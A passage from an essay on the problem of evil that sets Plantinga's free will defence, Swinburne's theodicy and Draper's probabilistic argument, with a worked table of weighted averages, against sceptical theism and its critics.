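Plantinga was answering J. L. Mackie, who had argued in 1955 that the existence of evil contradicts the existence of an all-powerful, perfectly good God. To show that two claims do not contradict each other, it is enough to find a third that is consistent with the first and together with it implies the second. Plantinga argued that perhaps God could not create free people who do moral good without also getting some who do wrong. This covers murder but not earthquakes or disease, so he added that free non-human persons,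 such as Satan and his followers, might cause those. Many readers find this absurd, but Plantinga did not need it to be true or even likely, only possible. As a reply to Mackie it does its job. As an explanation of earthquakes it has only the weakest kind of fit, since it is compatible with theism but nothing in theism as such makes it likely. (Christians who already believe in Satan for other reasons are better placed, though their belief then needs support of its own.)

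The British philosopher Richard Swinburne wanted to show that theism is probably true, not merely possible. In *The Existence of God* he held that an added hypothesis makes theism more complicated, and so less probable, unless theism itself gives reason to expect it. He therefore thought that theism would be less probable if theists had to blame fallen angels for natural disasters.

Swinburne's own explanation was that a good God would give people real responsibility for one another, which they can have only if they know how to cause harm and how to prevent it. They learn this by seeing harm happen. People know that a bite from a rabid dog can kill because others have died of one, and they can then choose to protect their neighbours, neglect them or even infect them. God could tell everyone what is dangerous, but Swinburne thought that people who constantly heard from God would find it too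 hard to choose wrongly, and so would have less freedom. He also thought that theists may need to suppose a life after death, in which God compensates people who suffered for the good of others. He counted this as a further hypothesis, but one that made theism only slightly less probable, because a good God would be likely to provide such a life.

An opponent may suspect that Swinburne would never have thought of some of these divine purposes if there had been no diseases to explain. That is a fair worry about how people come to see a reason as good. But people value responsibility and knowledge anyway, whereas the creationist has to assume that God had a particular preference for webbed feet.

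### Draper's weighted average

In 1989 the American philosopher Paul Draper gave the argument from evil a form that can be used to judge the worth of a theodicy. In *Draper's Argument*, Plantinga explains that Draper asks us to consider the whole pattern of pain and pleasure in the world, including how much of each there is, who experiences it and in what conditions. Draper compared theism with his "hypothesis of indifference", which holds that no non-human person, kind or cruel, is responsible for the condition of living things on Earth.

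Pain and pleasure mostly help animals survive and reproduce. Burns hurt, for example, and food tastes good. Some pain is useless, as in the last stages of cancer, but other parts of the body malfunction too. This is roughly what one would expect if nobody planned any of it for our benefit, because pain and pleasure work like everything else in biology. A good God would need moral reasons for allowing pain, and Draper saw no reason to expect those reasons to match biological usefulness so closely. He concluded that the pattern is much more surprising if theism is true.

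A theodicy can reduce the surprise, but only as far as theism makes the theodicy probable. Draper calculated the probability of the pattern given theism as a weighted average, using the formula that applied to the healer's shy powers. Take Swinburne's suggestion that God allows suffering so that people can learn how to help and harm one another. Suppose that the pattern has a probability of 0.5 on indifference, of 0.3 if God exists and has this reason, and of 0.02 if God exists and does not. If theism gives the theodicy a probability of 0.2, the average is

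0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.076.

The pattern is then about 6.6 times as likely on indifference as on theism, instead of 25 times. The table repeats the calculation for other values. Its last column is for someone who at first thinks theism and indifference equally likely and considers nothing else.

| Probability of the theodicy, if God exists | Probability of the pattern, if God exists | How far the pattern favours indifference | Belief in theism afterwards |
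|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 25 to 1 | 0.04 |
| 0.01 | 0.023 | 22 to 1 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.076 | 6.6 to 1 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 3.1 to 1 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.7 to 1 | 0.38 |

A theodicy that is merely possible, like Plantinga's fallen angels, might belong in the second row, where it makes almost no difference. Swinburne would put his own much lower down. Even in the last row, the pattern counts a little against theism, because the theodicy does not predict it as well as indifference does. Draper also pressed this point, arguing that much pain teaches nobody anything and improves nobody's character. He concluded that the theodicies he examined do not help much.

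Plantinga replied that even if Draper is right about the pattern, belief in God could still be reasonable. Most people hold some beliefs that are improbable on part of their evidence. Plantinga thinks theists may know God in a way more like perception or memory than inference, and if so, one unfavourable body of evidence may matter little. According to Internet Infidels, a website that publishes criticism of religion, Draper later answered that Plantinga had not shown that most theists' belief escapes the threat. He added that his argument could be significant without making most belief in God irrational. This second answer is right, since evidence can lower the probability of a belief without defeating it. How much it matters depends on what else a theist has to go on, as it did for Mitchell's believer.

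### Reasons we should not expect to see

Some theists offer no theodicy. In 1979 the American philosopher William Rowe described a fawn that dies slowly and unseen after a forest fire. Rowe could think of no good that its suffering served, and concluded that there was probably none. Stephen Wykstra replied in 1984 that this follows only if we could expect to see the good if there were one. Someone who sees no dog in a large garage has good reason to think that there is none, but seeing no fleas is little evidence that there are none. Wykstra argued that, compared with God, we are like a one-month-old baby who cannot understand why its parents allow it to feel pain. Philosophers call this view sceptical theism because its supporters doubt that we can judge God's reasons.

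Wykstra thought this was already implicit in the idea of a being who knows vastly more than we do, rather than an extra hypothesis. If so, it makes theism no less probable. Rowe disagreed. He argued that even if God knows of goods we can't imagine, it doesn't follow that the goods for which he allows suffering stay hidden from us after the suffering is over. To reach that conclusion, he said, one has to add to theism, perhaps by supposing that the goods lie in a distant future or another life. Rowe seems right that theism alone doesn't entail that the goods stay hidden. But theism may still make this fairly likely, and much likelier than any particular reason God might have for allowing the suffering, because the claim that the goods are hidden doesn't specify a reason.

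Draper argued instead that if God may have unknown reasons for allowing pain, he may equally have unknown reasons for preventing it. Appealing to unknown reasons therefore barely changes how theism compares with the hypothesis of indifference. A sceptical theist can avoid the comparison by refusing to say how probable the pattern is if God exists, but cannot then claim that God would probably create an orderly world or one fit for life. Swinburne relies on arguments that depend on such claims, so he needs a theodicy, while Plantinga can more easily do without one because he does not rest his belief on them.

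Critics object most strongly that this scepticism would also undermine everyday moral decisions. If the fawn's death may serve some good beyond our understanding, so may the death of a child drowning in front of us, and we seem to have no reason to save the child. Michael Bergmann and Michael Rea replied in 2005 that people should act on the reasons they know about. A doctor who gives a patient the best available drug acts rightly, even though the drug may have effects nobody can foresee. Theists may also believe that God has told them to help others. This answers the worry about action fairly well, and nonbelievers are no better at foreseeing the distant effects of saving a life.

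The reply is weaker where trust in God is concerned. Erik Wielenberg argued in 2010 that, if God may have unknown reasons for allowing terrible suffering, he may also have unknown reasons for telling us something false. A sceptical theist who relies on the Bible then has to explain why it is a safe guide. Kingsley objected to Gosse that God would not write a lie on the rocks, but a consistent sceptical theist cannot be so sure what God would do. Sceptical theists usually answer that we may trust geology, as we trust our eyes and memories, without first working out how likely God is to deceive us. That is a reasonable answer, and it gives them grounds to reject Gosse's account of fossils. But it does not rest on God's character, which most of Gosse's Christian critics had appealed to.
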